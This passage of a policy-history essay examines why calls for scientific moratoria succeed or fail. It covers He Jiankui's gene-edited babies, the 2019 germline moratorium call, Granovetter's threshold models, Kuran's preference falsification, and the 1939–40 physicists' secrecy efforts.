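|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford bioengineer and He Jiankui's former adviser | The plan, early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Says he discouraged the experiment, then urged him to get proper ethical approval |
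| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to He Jiankui's company | The plan, early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Asked why he would take such a risk with his career |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics, and sought investors for a related company |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford physician and gene-editing researcher | That an ethics panel had approved the plan, early in 2018 | Argued angrily against it |
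| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | The plan, and by autumn 2018 a suspicion that he had implanted an embryo | Tried to talk him out of it |
| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to the company | The pregnancy, in 2018 | Objected, and asked not to hear any more |

Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, was more supportive. He defended the research and told the Associated Press that he had been present when some participants gave their consent. His lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos the team had edited.

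In April 2018, seven months before the public found out, Quake, Efcavitch and others learned that a woman was carrying edited embryos. They hardly needed to forecast the birth, yet there is no record of any of them giving a public warning.

Their accounts suggest several reasons. Porteus heard nothing more after the meeting and assumed He Jiankui had given up. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," he told the Associated Press. Hurlbut thought a personal relationship might prevent foolish behaviour, and going public would have ended it. Efcavitch doubted that any pregnancy would be viable and secretly hoped the experiment would fail. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, found that scholars who had spoken to He Jiankui defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure of his intentions.

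Mello's emails are harder to explain this way, because he had no doubt that there was a pregnancy. Mello told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health without a real medical need. Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to the company, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019). Quake's reply to the same news began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Quake later said that he certainly did not approve of the experiment. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three, but published no details.

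It was also unclear whom they should have told. No international body enforced the rules of bioethics, and China's guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles", a phrase open to interpretation. He Jiankui said that a hospital ethics committee had approved his trial. The hospital later said that the committee had never met to discuss it and that it suspected the signatures had been forged, but a scientist in California could not easily have known that. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, accepted that those who kept quiet had broken no legal duty but thought they had failed in an ethical one.

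He Jiankui had described the secret trial in an official Chinese registry without telling Ferrell, who was planning to announce the births a month or two after a summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the entry and published his story the day before the summit opened.

### Did the 2017 report encourage him?

He Jiankui applied for ethical approval three weeks after the US academies published their report. At a dinner in Hong Kong, the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the committee that wrote the report, asked him about its principles and those in a similar British report. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

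The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son and a critic of Asilomar-style self-regulation, argues that the report helped to produce the experiment because it did not set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, the other co-chair, told Cohen that it was a stretch to read the report as permission. Charo doubted that He Jiankui would have stopped if her committee had recommended a moratorium.

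The dates count against the stronger version of Hurlbut's argument. Quake recalled that He Jiankui had mentioned his interest in making HIV-resistant babies a few years before 2018, and by January 2017 he was presenting results from embryos. His trial also plainly failed the report's criteria, because there were ordinary ways to avoid HIV and the gene he disabled did not cause a disease. The report probably did not give him the idea, but it may have helped him believe that his colleagues would approve, since he could persuade himself that he had met its conditions. He would have found that harder if the report had flatly rejected germline editing.

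### Condemnation, and a pathway to trials

Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration that called it crazy, and on 29 November the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work. He Jiankui lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Anyone who had read the statements of the previous three years could have predicted the anger. Efcavitch privately predicted it, and thought He Jiankui much more likely to be "demonized" than "lionized". He Jiankui apparently didn't expect it. Doudna met him in his hotel a few hours after the story broke and found him surprised by the criticism. He asked her whether he should mention the babies in his talk.

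The summit organisers' formal response was more surprising to people who expected the scandal to strengthen the norm. The organisers called the experiment irresponsible and repeated that it was too early for clinical trials, but they did not ask for a moratorium. In the same statement, published by the National Academies, they wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, meaning an agreed series of steps from the laboratory to patients.

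Someone who had followed the organisers as well as the headlines would have been less surprised. Four of the 14 (Baltimore, Charo, George Daley and Doudna) had co-written *A Prudent Path Forward*, and several had served on the 2017 committee. They were continuing a policy they had helped to shape, and evidently did not think one scientist's misconduct was a reason to abandon it.

### The call of 13 March 2019

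Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and his colleague Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, disagreed. After the news from Hong Kong they recruited other researchers and ethicists. Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 18 people from seven countries, published the commentary *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. Berg signed it, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier, Doudna's partner in developing CRISPR.

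They asked every country to commit voluntarily to allowing no clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), a country could go ahead only if it gave public notice, consulted other countries about whether the plan was wise, and made sure that its own society broadly agreed. WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* (2019) adds that the notice and discussion might take about two years. An international body, either independent or within the World Health Organization (WHO), would coordinate all this.

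The signatories exempted laboratory research and treatments that changed only a patient's own body. They restored the call for societal consensus that the 2017 committee had dropped, but asked for that consensus country by country.

NIH endorsed the call the same day. Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019) quotes Collins as saying that a moratorium should take effect immediately. He told the Los Angeles Times that this was the US government's position, cleared at the highest levels. He said elsewhere that he generally opposed moratoriums, but he had long opposed germline editing, so his support was not a great surprise.

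In the Royal Society's *Statement on call for moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing* (2019), the heads of three academies wrote that they shared the signatories' concerns, but they did not endorse a moratorium. They instead described the international commission they were setting up to define criteria for judging proposed trials. Yet one of the three, Victor Dzau, told reporters that he fully supported the commentary's proposals.

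Doudna, who had turned down Zhang's request to sign, feared a moratorium would drive people into hiding. In Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, she also argued that the time for a moratorium had passed and the world now needed enforceable requirements, with penalties such as closing an offender's laboratory. Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to lift the halt, and whether it would encourage legislators to impose stricter bans. The geneticist George Church pointed out that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere already restricted germline editing more than a voluntary scheme would.

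Sarah Norcross, the director of a British fertility and genetics charity, told BioNews that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, because he had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. She was probably right about him, but the signatories also wanted to influence governments that might one day license a trial openly. Daley's questions were more serious for that purpose. The signatories had proposed how long the halt should last, but they had no authority to decide whether a society had reached consensus, and it was not clear that anyone else did.

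### Why Berg's signature was not enough

Berg signed calls for restraint in 1974 and 2019. The first brought about a moratorium within weeks, but the second never led governments to agree on one. In 1974 the signatories asked their own colleagues to stop, whereas in 2019 Lander and colleagues asked governments to make commitments. Most of the scientists who read the 2019 commentary had nothing to give up because they had no intention of making a gene-edited baby.

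The people most likely to break the norm were also not subject to the peer pressure that had helped in 1974. A private fertility clinic needs customers and a cooperative government, but it can operate without the respect of scientists at the Broad Institute. Even NIH had little leverage because US law already barred federal funding for heritable changes to embryos, so unlike in 2014, there were no grants to withhold.

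The leaders of the field were also divided, a problem Berg's committee had avoided by inviting likely critics to sign. Of the people who wrote *A Prudent Path Forward*, only Berg signed the 2019 call, and none of the 14 organisers of the Hong Kong summit did. A government that wanted scientific advice could choose between a moratorium and the academies' commission, which was not yet asking governments to do anything.

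Much of this was foreseeable. The academies and the experts they convened had declined to call for a moratorium in December 2015, February 2017 and November 2018, and by the third occasion they had publicly committed to working towards trials. The German Ethics Council had also noted in 2017 that governments failed in 2003 to agree on a binding convention against reproductive cloning, which had far fewer defenders than germline editing. In December 2018, a careful observer could have been fairly confident that prominent scientists would call for a moratorium and that governments would not agree on one.

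It was harder to predict exactly who would sign the 2019 call. Luigi Naldini and Sharon Terry both signed it, although they had sat on the 2017 committee that some critics accused of giving germline editing a green light. Membership of an earlier committee was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to how scientists would react.

### From 2019 to 2026

WHO's expert committee met the week after the call. Its first proposal, The Transmitter reported, was a registry of gene-editing studies, with journals refusing to publish unregistered work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* noted with disappointment that the committee had not taken up the moratorium. But in May the German Ethics Council (2019) called for a moratorium on clinical use and a binding international agreement. The council now thought germline editing too risky for the present but did not rule it out in principle.

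In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he planned to implant edited embryos. According to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*, he first chose CCR5, the gene that He Jiankui had edited, and later switched to a gene linked to inherited deafness. Rebrikov announced his plans in advance, as the signatories had wanted, but seven months of worldwide condemnation had not deterred him.

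In September 2020, the academies' commission advised against attempting a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It also described which uses might come first, beginning with serious single-gene diseases in families with few or no other options. In July 2021, WHO's committee published its recommendations, which included a confidential way to report worrying research. People in Porteus's position had lacked one in 2018. Neither body called for a global moratorium.

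An amendment to Chinese law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo when the circumstances are serious. In the United States, Congress has continued to bar the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials that involve such embryos, which amounts to a ban.

The five-year moratorium that Lander and colleagues had suggested would have ended in 2024. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. This was probably the easiest of all the calls to foresee, because Lanphier had chaired the alliance when he called for a halt in 2015, and its members still had the same reason to worry that a scandal over gene-edited babies would damage treatments for patients.

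Some investors, however, were supporting germline editing. KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, broadcast in December 2025, discussed reports that companies near San Francisco were working towards edited babies. One of them, Preventive, has backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, is a former student of Doudna's. According to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, Preventive aims to prevent hereditary disease and has been looking for a site abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible. In 2015 Doudna and her co-authors had asked scientists to discourage such moves to lax jurisdictions.

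These companies have websites and investors, so the next attempt may come with much more public warning than He Jiankui's trial, which he hid. Forecasters on Metaculus already expect the norm to weaken. They have given a 60% chance that some country will officially approve therapeutic editing of human embryos before 2035, and have predicted that about 35 gene-edited babies will have been born worldwide by the end of 2029.

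## Why are sudden shifts in norms hard to predict, even for insiders?

A scientist's decision to stop an experiment often depends on who else will stop. A halt across a field can therefore depend on one or two people, and an observer who misjudges them will get the outcome badly wrong. Those people may also be hiding what they think. Insiders face both problems, because even they have to guess what their colleagues think and will do. Surveys can sometimes uncover hidden support for a change, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will come.

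### Ten laboratories

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. His central idea is the participation threshold, the number of others who must act before a given person or organisation will. His main example was a crowd that might riot, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, migration and walking out of boring lectures.

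In a hypothetical field, ten laboratories, A to J, are all running an experiment that some people consider dangerous. Laboratory A has a threshold of 0, so it will stop even if nobody else does. B has a threshold of 1, C has 2, and so on up to J, which will stop only after the other nine have. When A stops, B sees this and stops too. That makes two, which is enough for C, and so on until all ten have stopped.

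Now suppose B worries a little more about losing ground to its rivals, and its threshold rises from 1 to 2. A stops as before, but B and C will each stop only after two other laboratories have, and the rest are waiting for more than two, so no one follows A. The average threshold in the field has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Finally, suppose the head of A calls the head of B and they agree to stop on the same day. C now sees two laboratories that have stopped, D soon sees three, and once again all ten stop.

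| Thresholds, A to J | What happens | Laboratories that stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A stops alone and each of the others follows in turn | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A stops alone and nobody follows | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A and B agree in private to stop together | 10 |

B has to take a small risk here, because it wanted two companions and has only A. A joint letter from A, B and C would remove the difficulty by giving B and C two companions each, which is enough for both without either lowering its threshold. Berg's committee arranged something like this when it met for a day at MIT and later brought in scientists who were doing the experiments. An outsider who knew every laboratory's threshold, but not that the committee was meeting, could still have predicted that the halt would fail.

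Afterward, people would probably attribute the outcome to the field's character. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the large riot and a "demented troublemaker" for the riot of one, although the two crowds differed by a single person. Commentators might similarly praise the scientists' sense of responsibility if ten laboratories stopped, but call the field reckless if only laboratory A did.

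The result also holds when thresholds do not form a neat sequence. At each step, the people acting are those whose thresholds are no higher than the share of the group that has already acted, and the process ends when that share stops changing. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread. No more than about six people ended up rioting until the standard deviation passed about 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. A forecaster would have to know the spread of a group's thresholds very precisely to tell which side of that point the group was on.

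The outcome also depends on who happens to be present. Granovetter imagined a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0% to 99% of the crowd, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody is willing to go first. In another 14%, one person is willing to go first but nobody is ready to go second. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds exactly matched the city's distribution. The scientists who voted in June 1973 to write to the National Academy of Sciences were the ones still at the Gordon Conference on its last morning, and a different group might have voted differently.

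Friendship makes prediction harder still. When Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the crowd that had produced a riot of 100 usually produced a riot of one. The crowd that had produced a riot of one was much steadier, and its riots rarely grew beyond five or ten people. Molecular biologists in 1974 knew one another well, so even someone who knew all their thresholds might also have needed to know who listened to whom.

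Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to Granovetter's model and showed that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the group more predictable, because the outcome then depends less on the exact thresholds. In the example of the ten laboratories, suppose that, once A has stopped, B and C each have a 10% chance every week of stopping without waiting for a second laboratory. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19% in any given week, but about 88% over ten weeks, and the rest then follow. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the halt would spread, but would have little idea which week it would start spreading.

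Granovetter stressed that a threshold describes what people do, not what they think is right. He cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right but went along to avoid losing face. Ten laboratories could therefore stop without adopting a norm of self-restraint. The model explains little when people are not responding to one another, as when everyone opens an umbrella because it is raining. The 2014 funding pause was mostly such a case, since laboratories stopped because their funder told them to.

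### Opinions that people hide

In the example, an observer could at least have asked each laboratory for its threshold. The economist Timur Kuran argues that in politics people often conceal theirs. He calls this preference falsification, meaning that social pressure leads people to express views in public that differ from their private ones.

In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, each person weighs reputation and integrity when deciding what to say in public. Reputation matters because supporters of the stronger side reward their allies and punish their opponents, and integrity matters because people dislike pretending. Someone who strongly wants change will speak up when only a few others have, while someone who mildly wants it will wait until the opposition looks strong. Everyone ignores the effect of their own choice on the outcome, since one voice among millions makes almost no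 difference.

An unpopular government can therefore look completely secure. Kuran compares imaginary societies in which everybody supports the government in public. In one, people would have to believe that more than 50% of the public backed the opposition before it began to grow by itself, and it would then grow to 80%. In another, a belief that it had just over 20% would be enough, and it would then win over everybody. Kuran measures the potential for revolution by subtracting the level of support people must believe the opposition has from the level it would then reach, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second. But an observer who could see only public behaviour would see no opposition in either.

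In Kuran's model, growing private discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one version he describes, a fifth of the population privately sides entirely with the opposition, yet nobody says so. A forecaster who noticed that people were becoming unhappier could therefore conclude that an upheaval was more likely, but not that it was near.

Kuran's strongest historical evidence is that insiders failed to foresee revolutions even though they had excellent information and every reason to use it well. Weeks before the tsar fell in 1917, Lenin told Swiss listeners that men of his age would die before the revolution came to Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly saying that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close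 associates that the shah would probably survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Kuran argues that by hiding their hostility, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. He predicted that revolutions would keep taking the world by surprise, and put that prediction in the title of a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

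The evidence that people had been hiding their views is weaker than the evidence that they were surprised. Much of it dates from after a government fell, when people who had served it had good reason to say their support had been insincere. Kuran acknowledges this problem in the case of Iran. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp points to surveys from 1990 which suggest that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, some of them marched because they were too hopeful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public thought its government invincible. But the surveys took place after the protesters had won, and the protesters may have remembered being more confident than they were.

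Kuran also explains why a surprising revolution soon looks inevitable. Once people feel safe, they reveal grievances they had hidden, and historians can build almost any explanation out of them. Participants exaggerate how early they joined. People also expect a large event to have a large cause, so they overlook accidents and misjudgments. Marxist historians of 1917, for example, noticed the many strikes of the preceding decades but tended to miss that far fewer occurred in the final decade than in the one before it. All this adds to ordinary hindsight bias, because the record changes after the event.

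Reviewers who disliked a biologist's opinions in 1973 could affect her grants and papers, though she did not face a secret police. In the biology cases, the clearest signs of preference falsification concern people who hid doubts about restraint. Cohen said that opponents were afraid to speak at Asilomar, and Berg recalled that members of his committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk. Such doubts affect whether a halt will last. Kuran argues that new revolutionary governments fear their own supporters because people who joined under pressure may leave as soon as it seems safe. The organisers at Asilomar, who expected to lose a vote, seem to have had a similar worry.

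A computer model by Centola and colleagues (2005) bears on whether a whole field could keep up a moratorium that most of its members privately opposed. In the model, a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. The norm never spread when everyone could see everyone else, but it could spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours. Leading molecular biologists in 1974 were in close contact across two continents, which counts a little against the idea that the moratorium held only because scientists pretended to support it. However, the model is too simple to settle the matter, and Cohen's testimony supports that idea.

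### Opinions that people do not hold yet

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied Kuran's argument to social norms in general. In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), he argued that social arrangements are often more fragile than they look because they rest on norms that people may not be very attached to. People who want to change a norm, whom he calls norm entrepreneurs, can exploit this by showing that others share their objections.

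Sunstein (2018), in *Growing Outrage*, recalls seeing an older professor stroke a law student's hair in the late 1980s. He told the student that this was inappropriate, and she replied that it was fine and that the man was old. Half an hour later she came to Sunstein's office in tears, said that the professor did it all the time, and asked Sunstein to tell no one. Anyone who had heard only her first answer would have thought she had no complaint.

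In *Growing Outrage*, Sunstein also describes a process in which people form new objections rather than reveal hidden ones. In 2015, Black students at Harvard Law School asked him what he thought of the school's seal, which had come from a slave-owner, and he had no idea what they meant. Hardly anyone had been angry about the seal before 2014, yet the school dropped it in 2016. The protest drew on older views about race, but Sunstein thinks most people's objection to the seal was new. *Unleashed* (2018) makes the same distinction between revealing existing preferences and creating new ones, and calls movements that depend on concealed preferences "exceedingly difficult to predict".

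New opinions may be an even greater obstacle to prediction than hidden ones, because questioning people cannot reveal a view that nobody has formed. Berg's change of mind in 1971 looks like an example, since there is no sign that he was hiding a worry before Pollack telephoned. Even in a confidential interview that morning, he would have said that he intended to go ahead.

Discussion can also push a group to a more extreme position than its members held beforehand. Sunstein describes an experiment with about 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each privately rated how severely a defendant deserved punishment, from 0 to 8, and then joined a group of six that had to agree on a rating. Groups whose members had favoured severe punishment usually chose a rating above their median, while those whose members had favoured leniency went below it. If small committees of scientists behave the same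 way, a worried committee would tend to issue a stronger statement than someone who had interviewed every member beforehand would predict. But the effect could be smaller among biologists who would have to give up their own experiments than among jurors punishing a stranger.

A more recent essay, *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025), lists the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the events that Kuran's idea helps to explain. The variety of that list is a reason for slight suspicion, because almost any surprise can be attributed to hidden preferences after it has happened. The idea is much more convincing when somebody measured those preferences beforehand.

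### Hidden support in Riyadh

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, the economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied what young married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women working outside the home. By custom, husbands had the final say on whether their wives took jobs, and only 4% of the men in a national survey in early 2018 had a wife working outside the home.

The researchers recruited 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About three-quarters of them guessed too low.

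The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who were not told the number, 23% chose the service, and being told raised that share by 9 percentage points. Three to five months later, the wives of men who were told were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6%) and to have interviewed for one (up 5 points from 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them were working.

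To check whether the men had simply said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some men received a list of controversial policies and reported only how many they supported, without saying which. Others received the same list with an item about women working added. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the level of support for women working, without any man having to reveal his own view. This method put support at 80%, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly. In the same survey, 92% of the men underestimated how many others agreed.

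*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, found largely the same underestimate among both men and women. But it found markedly different patterns on questions about how mothers' work affects the family. Researchers who ask about a norm only in general terms may therefore miss the part that people disagree about.

This study is a serious reply to Kuran because it shows that hidden support is sometimes quite easy to find. It also partly answers the complaint that preference falsification explains everything after the fact, since the researchers measured the men's opinions first and then changed some of their behaviour by correcting their beliefs.

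That reply is much weaker on timing. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a survey from 2010 and 2011 had already found that 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 supported women working outside the home. An analyst with that figure could have correctly said that the norm was fragile. But seven years later hardly any young husbands had a wife who worked outside the home, so the figure would have been a poor basis for predicting change within a year or two.

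### What would a survey of scientists reveal?

Suppose someone had surveyed molecular biologists anonymously in early 1974, asking whether they favoured a halt to certain experiments and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. A large gap between the two answers would have been informative. If most biologists wanted a halt but believed they were alone, a public letter might have moved the field quickly. The letter would probably have failed if most opposed a halt and believed their colleagues did too.

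The survey could also have included a question about how many other laboratories would have to stop before the respondent did. The answers would be less reliable, because people often don't know what they would do in a situation they have never faced. Granovetter thought thresholds were hard to measure with confidence before people acted. People can also approve of something without acting on it. In the Saudi study, 87% of the men approved of women working, but only about a third chose the job service, even after learning how many others agreed.

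A sample of the field would not be enough either. In the example of the ten laboratories, the outcome depends on whether B's threshold is 1 or 2, so a survey that leaves out B, or records its answer slightly wrong, can produce a forecast of one instead of the correct ten. National polls can leave out almost everybody because no single voter matters much, but one laboratory can change the outcome when only a handful can do the research. The germline editing case is more extreme, since a survey in 2017 could have found that 999 in 1,000 scientists opposed making an edited baby and still have provided no information about He Jiankui.

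An opinion survey would not have predicted some of the events that mattered, such as Boyer mentioning his experiment at a conference, or officials starting to discuss a funding pause after accidents in their own laboratories. Anyone writing a survey in early 1974 would also have had to think of asking about a halt, when even the Academy's planned committee was describing its task as a review.

Publishing a survey of biologists' private views would have changed what it measured. Kuran pointed out that announcing that a revolution is likely might set one off or prompt the government to prevent it. The Saudi experiment is direct evidence of this, because learning a single true number changed what some families did. A survey showing that most biologists secretly favoured a halt could have had the same effect as Berg's letter, and opponents of a halt would have had good reason to dispute it. To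 avoid influencing the field, a forecaster would have to keep the findings private, and then nobody else could check the forecast.

### Tests of foresight

A few researchers have directly tested how well people or models can anticipate social change. Granovetter describes an early attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold for adopting it, then predicted adoption in the other five.

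When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, Dozier's predictions were worse than ones from ordinary statistics that ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions improved dramatically, and many were almost completely accurate. The model therefore works when a forecaster knows a good deal about thresholds. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began, so Dozier did not show that a forecaster could know enough in time.

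In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2019) used almost two million cables that US diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979 to ask whether people can recognise important events while they are happening. Government historians later chose a tiny fraction of these cables for the official record of American foreign policy, which gave the researchers a measure of what proved important. A cable's perceived importance at the time only weakly predicted whether the historians would choose it. Machine-learning models that also used the text did better, but they still missed many cables that the historians chose and flagged many that the historians did not.

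The diplomats were insiders, so the study is relevant to the experts in the biology cases. But recognising that an event is important differs from predicting that it will happen, and historians choose documents partly for how well they tell a story. The study is better evidence about how well people recognise trigger events. A scientist who heard Boyer's talk in June 1973 had to pick it out from that year's other striking results, and the cables suggest that people do this badly, both raising false alarms and missing important events.

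In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and forecast each measure month by month for a year. The first tournament had 86 teams, and a second, held six months later with newer data, had 120. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that a measure would stay near its past average or continue its recent trend. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

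Expertise in the particular subject helped forecasters somewhat, although being a social scientist in general did not. Teams were also more accurate when they worked across disciplines, kept their models simple and relied on past data.

These tournaments mostly concerned measures that move gradually, which gives simple methods an advantage because next month usually resembles this one. Predicting no change would usually be right about scientific restraint too, but it is almost worthless there because it misses the sudden shifts. Someone who predicted at the start of every month from June 1973 to July 1974 that biologists would not call for a halt that month would have been right thirteen times out of fourteen, and wrong only in July 1974, when the Berg letter appeared.

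## Which warning signs came before restraint, and how often did they mislead?

Forecasters who cannot learn what scientists privately think can still watch for outward signs, such as warnings from scientists in the field or a recent accident. Several of these signs came before the biology cases, but they also came before calls for restraint that failed. Nobody has a full count of the failures, so the rate at which each sign misleads is unknown. Even if a sign comes before most halts, a halt can still be unlikely when that sign appears.

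### Seven signs in three cases

The table compares the cases on signs someone could have looked for at the time. The last column covers the March 2019 call for a moratorium.

| Sign | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Germline editing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm raised by insiders | Yes, by people who used the technique or worked close to it | Partly: some critics were virologists or microbiologists, but leading flu researchers objected | Yes, including two pioneers of CRISPR |
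| Recent accident or technical leap | Easy splicing, from 1972 | Accidents, though none in a gain-of-function experiment | Birth of the edited twins |
| Earlier smaller meeting or pause | Several meetings, and Berg's own postponement | Flu researchers' pause in 2012 | Meetings, but no pause |
| Prominent sponsors | Yes | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides |
| Narrow request with an end condition | Yes | Critics named an end condition, but "curtailed" was vague | Yes: clinical use only, for perhaps five years |
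| Funder able to enforce it | Yes, though NIH left it to the scientists | Yes, and it did | No |
| Little money at stake | Yes, at that time | Yes, 18 projects at first | Yes, since hardly anyone planned to do it |
| What followed | Voluntary halt | Funding pause | No agreed moratorium |

The germline call had almost as many signs in its favour as the Berg letter, but governments did not adopt it. The clearest difference in the table is that the germline call had no funder with leverage behind it. The two calls also had different audiences, and three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

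Some of these signs can be found almost anywhere. A fast-moving field has a technical leap every year or two. Calls for restraint seldom reach the newspapers without prominent sponsors, so nearly every call that historians remember had such sponsors.

A worse problem is that all three cases are in the table because restraint followed. A doctor cannot learn whether a cough predicts pneumonia by examining only pneumonia patients, since she also needs to know how many people cough and never develop it. The table would also need alarms that led to no restraint, or led to it only on a second attempt.

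### Physicists who refused, then agreed

Time described the Berg letter as the first such attempt at self-policing by scientists since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing research on the atom. The physicists wanted to withhold results rather than halt experiments, so their request was not a moratorium as defined here. But it posed a similar forecasting problem, because each laboratory had to give something up while its rivals might carry on.

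In Britain in 1935, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues in a few countries, because he thought a nuclear chain reaction might make enormous bombs possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely alien.

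Szilard learned of uranium fission in New York in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Germany had by then invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

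Support for the plan then grew quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. A rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was the only important one that had not joined.

Early in April Joliot cabled that he meant to publish. His team disliked secrecy in principle and feared losing both credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible to them. The French published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

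At the start of April, the plan had the backing of insiders and several famous supporters. It followed a major technical advance, and its request was narrow and would lapse once the danger had passed. One laboratory refused, partly because its members did not know how many others had agreed, and its refusal made the plan fail. This resembles the example of the ten laboratories, in which the outcome depended on B.

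The physicists tried again in 1940. The US government's uranium committee would not impose secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the *Physical Review* published a Berkeley discovery that was a first step towards plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee, proposing that they send fission papers to the committee before publication. Scientists whose papers it withheld would eventually get credit for the original date.

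Within weeks Breit's committee had complete control over what American journals published on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the scheme. Anyone who had concluded from Joliot's refusal that physicists would never accept secrecy would have been proved wrong within fourteen months.

Several things had changed by then. France was collapsing, the plan came from a respected institution, journal editors could enforce it, and authors no longer had to give up credit. Scientists in France and Britain had already stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so Breit did not need to persuade the Paris scientists. The war was probably the most important change, but the others came at about the same time, so the case doesn't show whether the war alone would have been enough.

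### A call that persuaded people of everything but the halt

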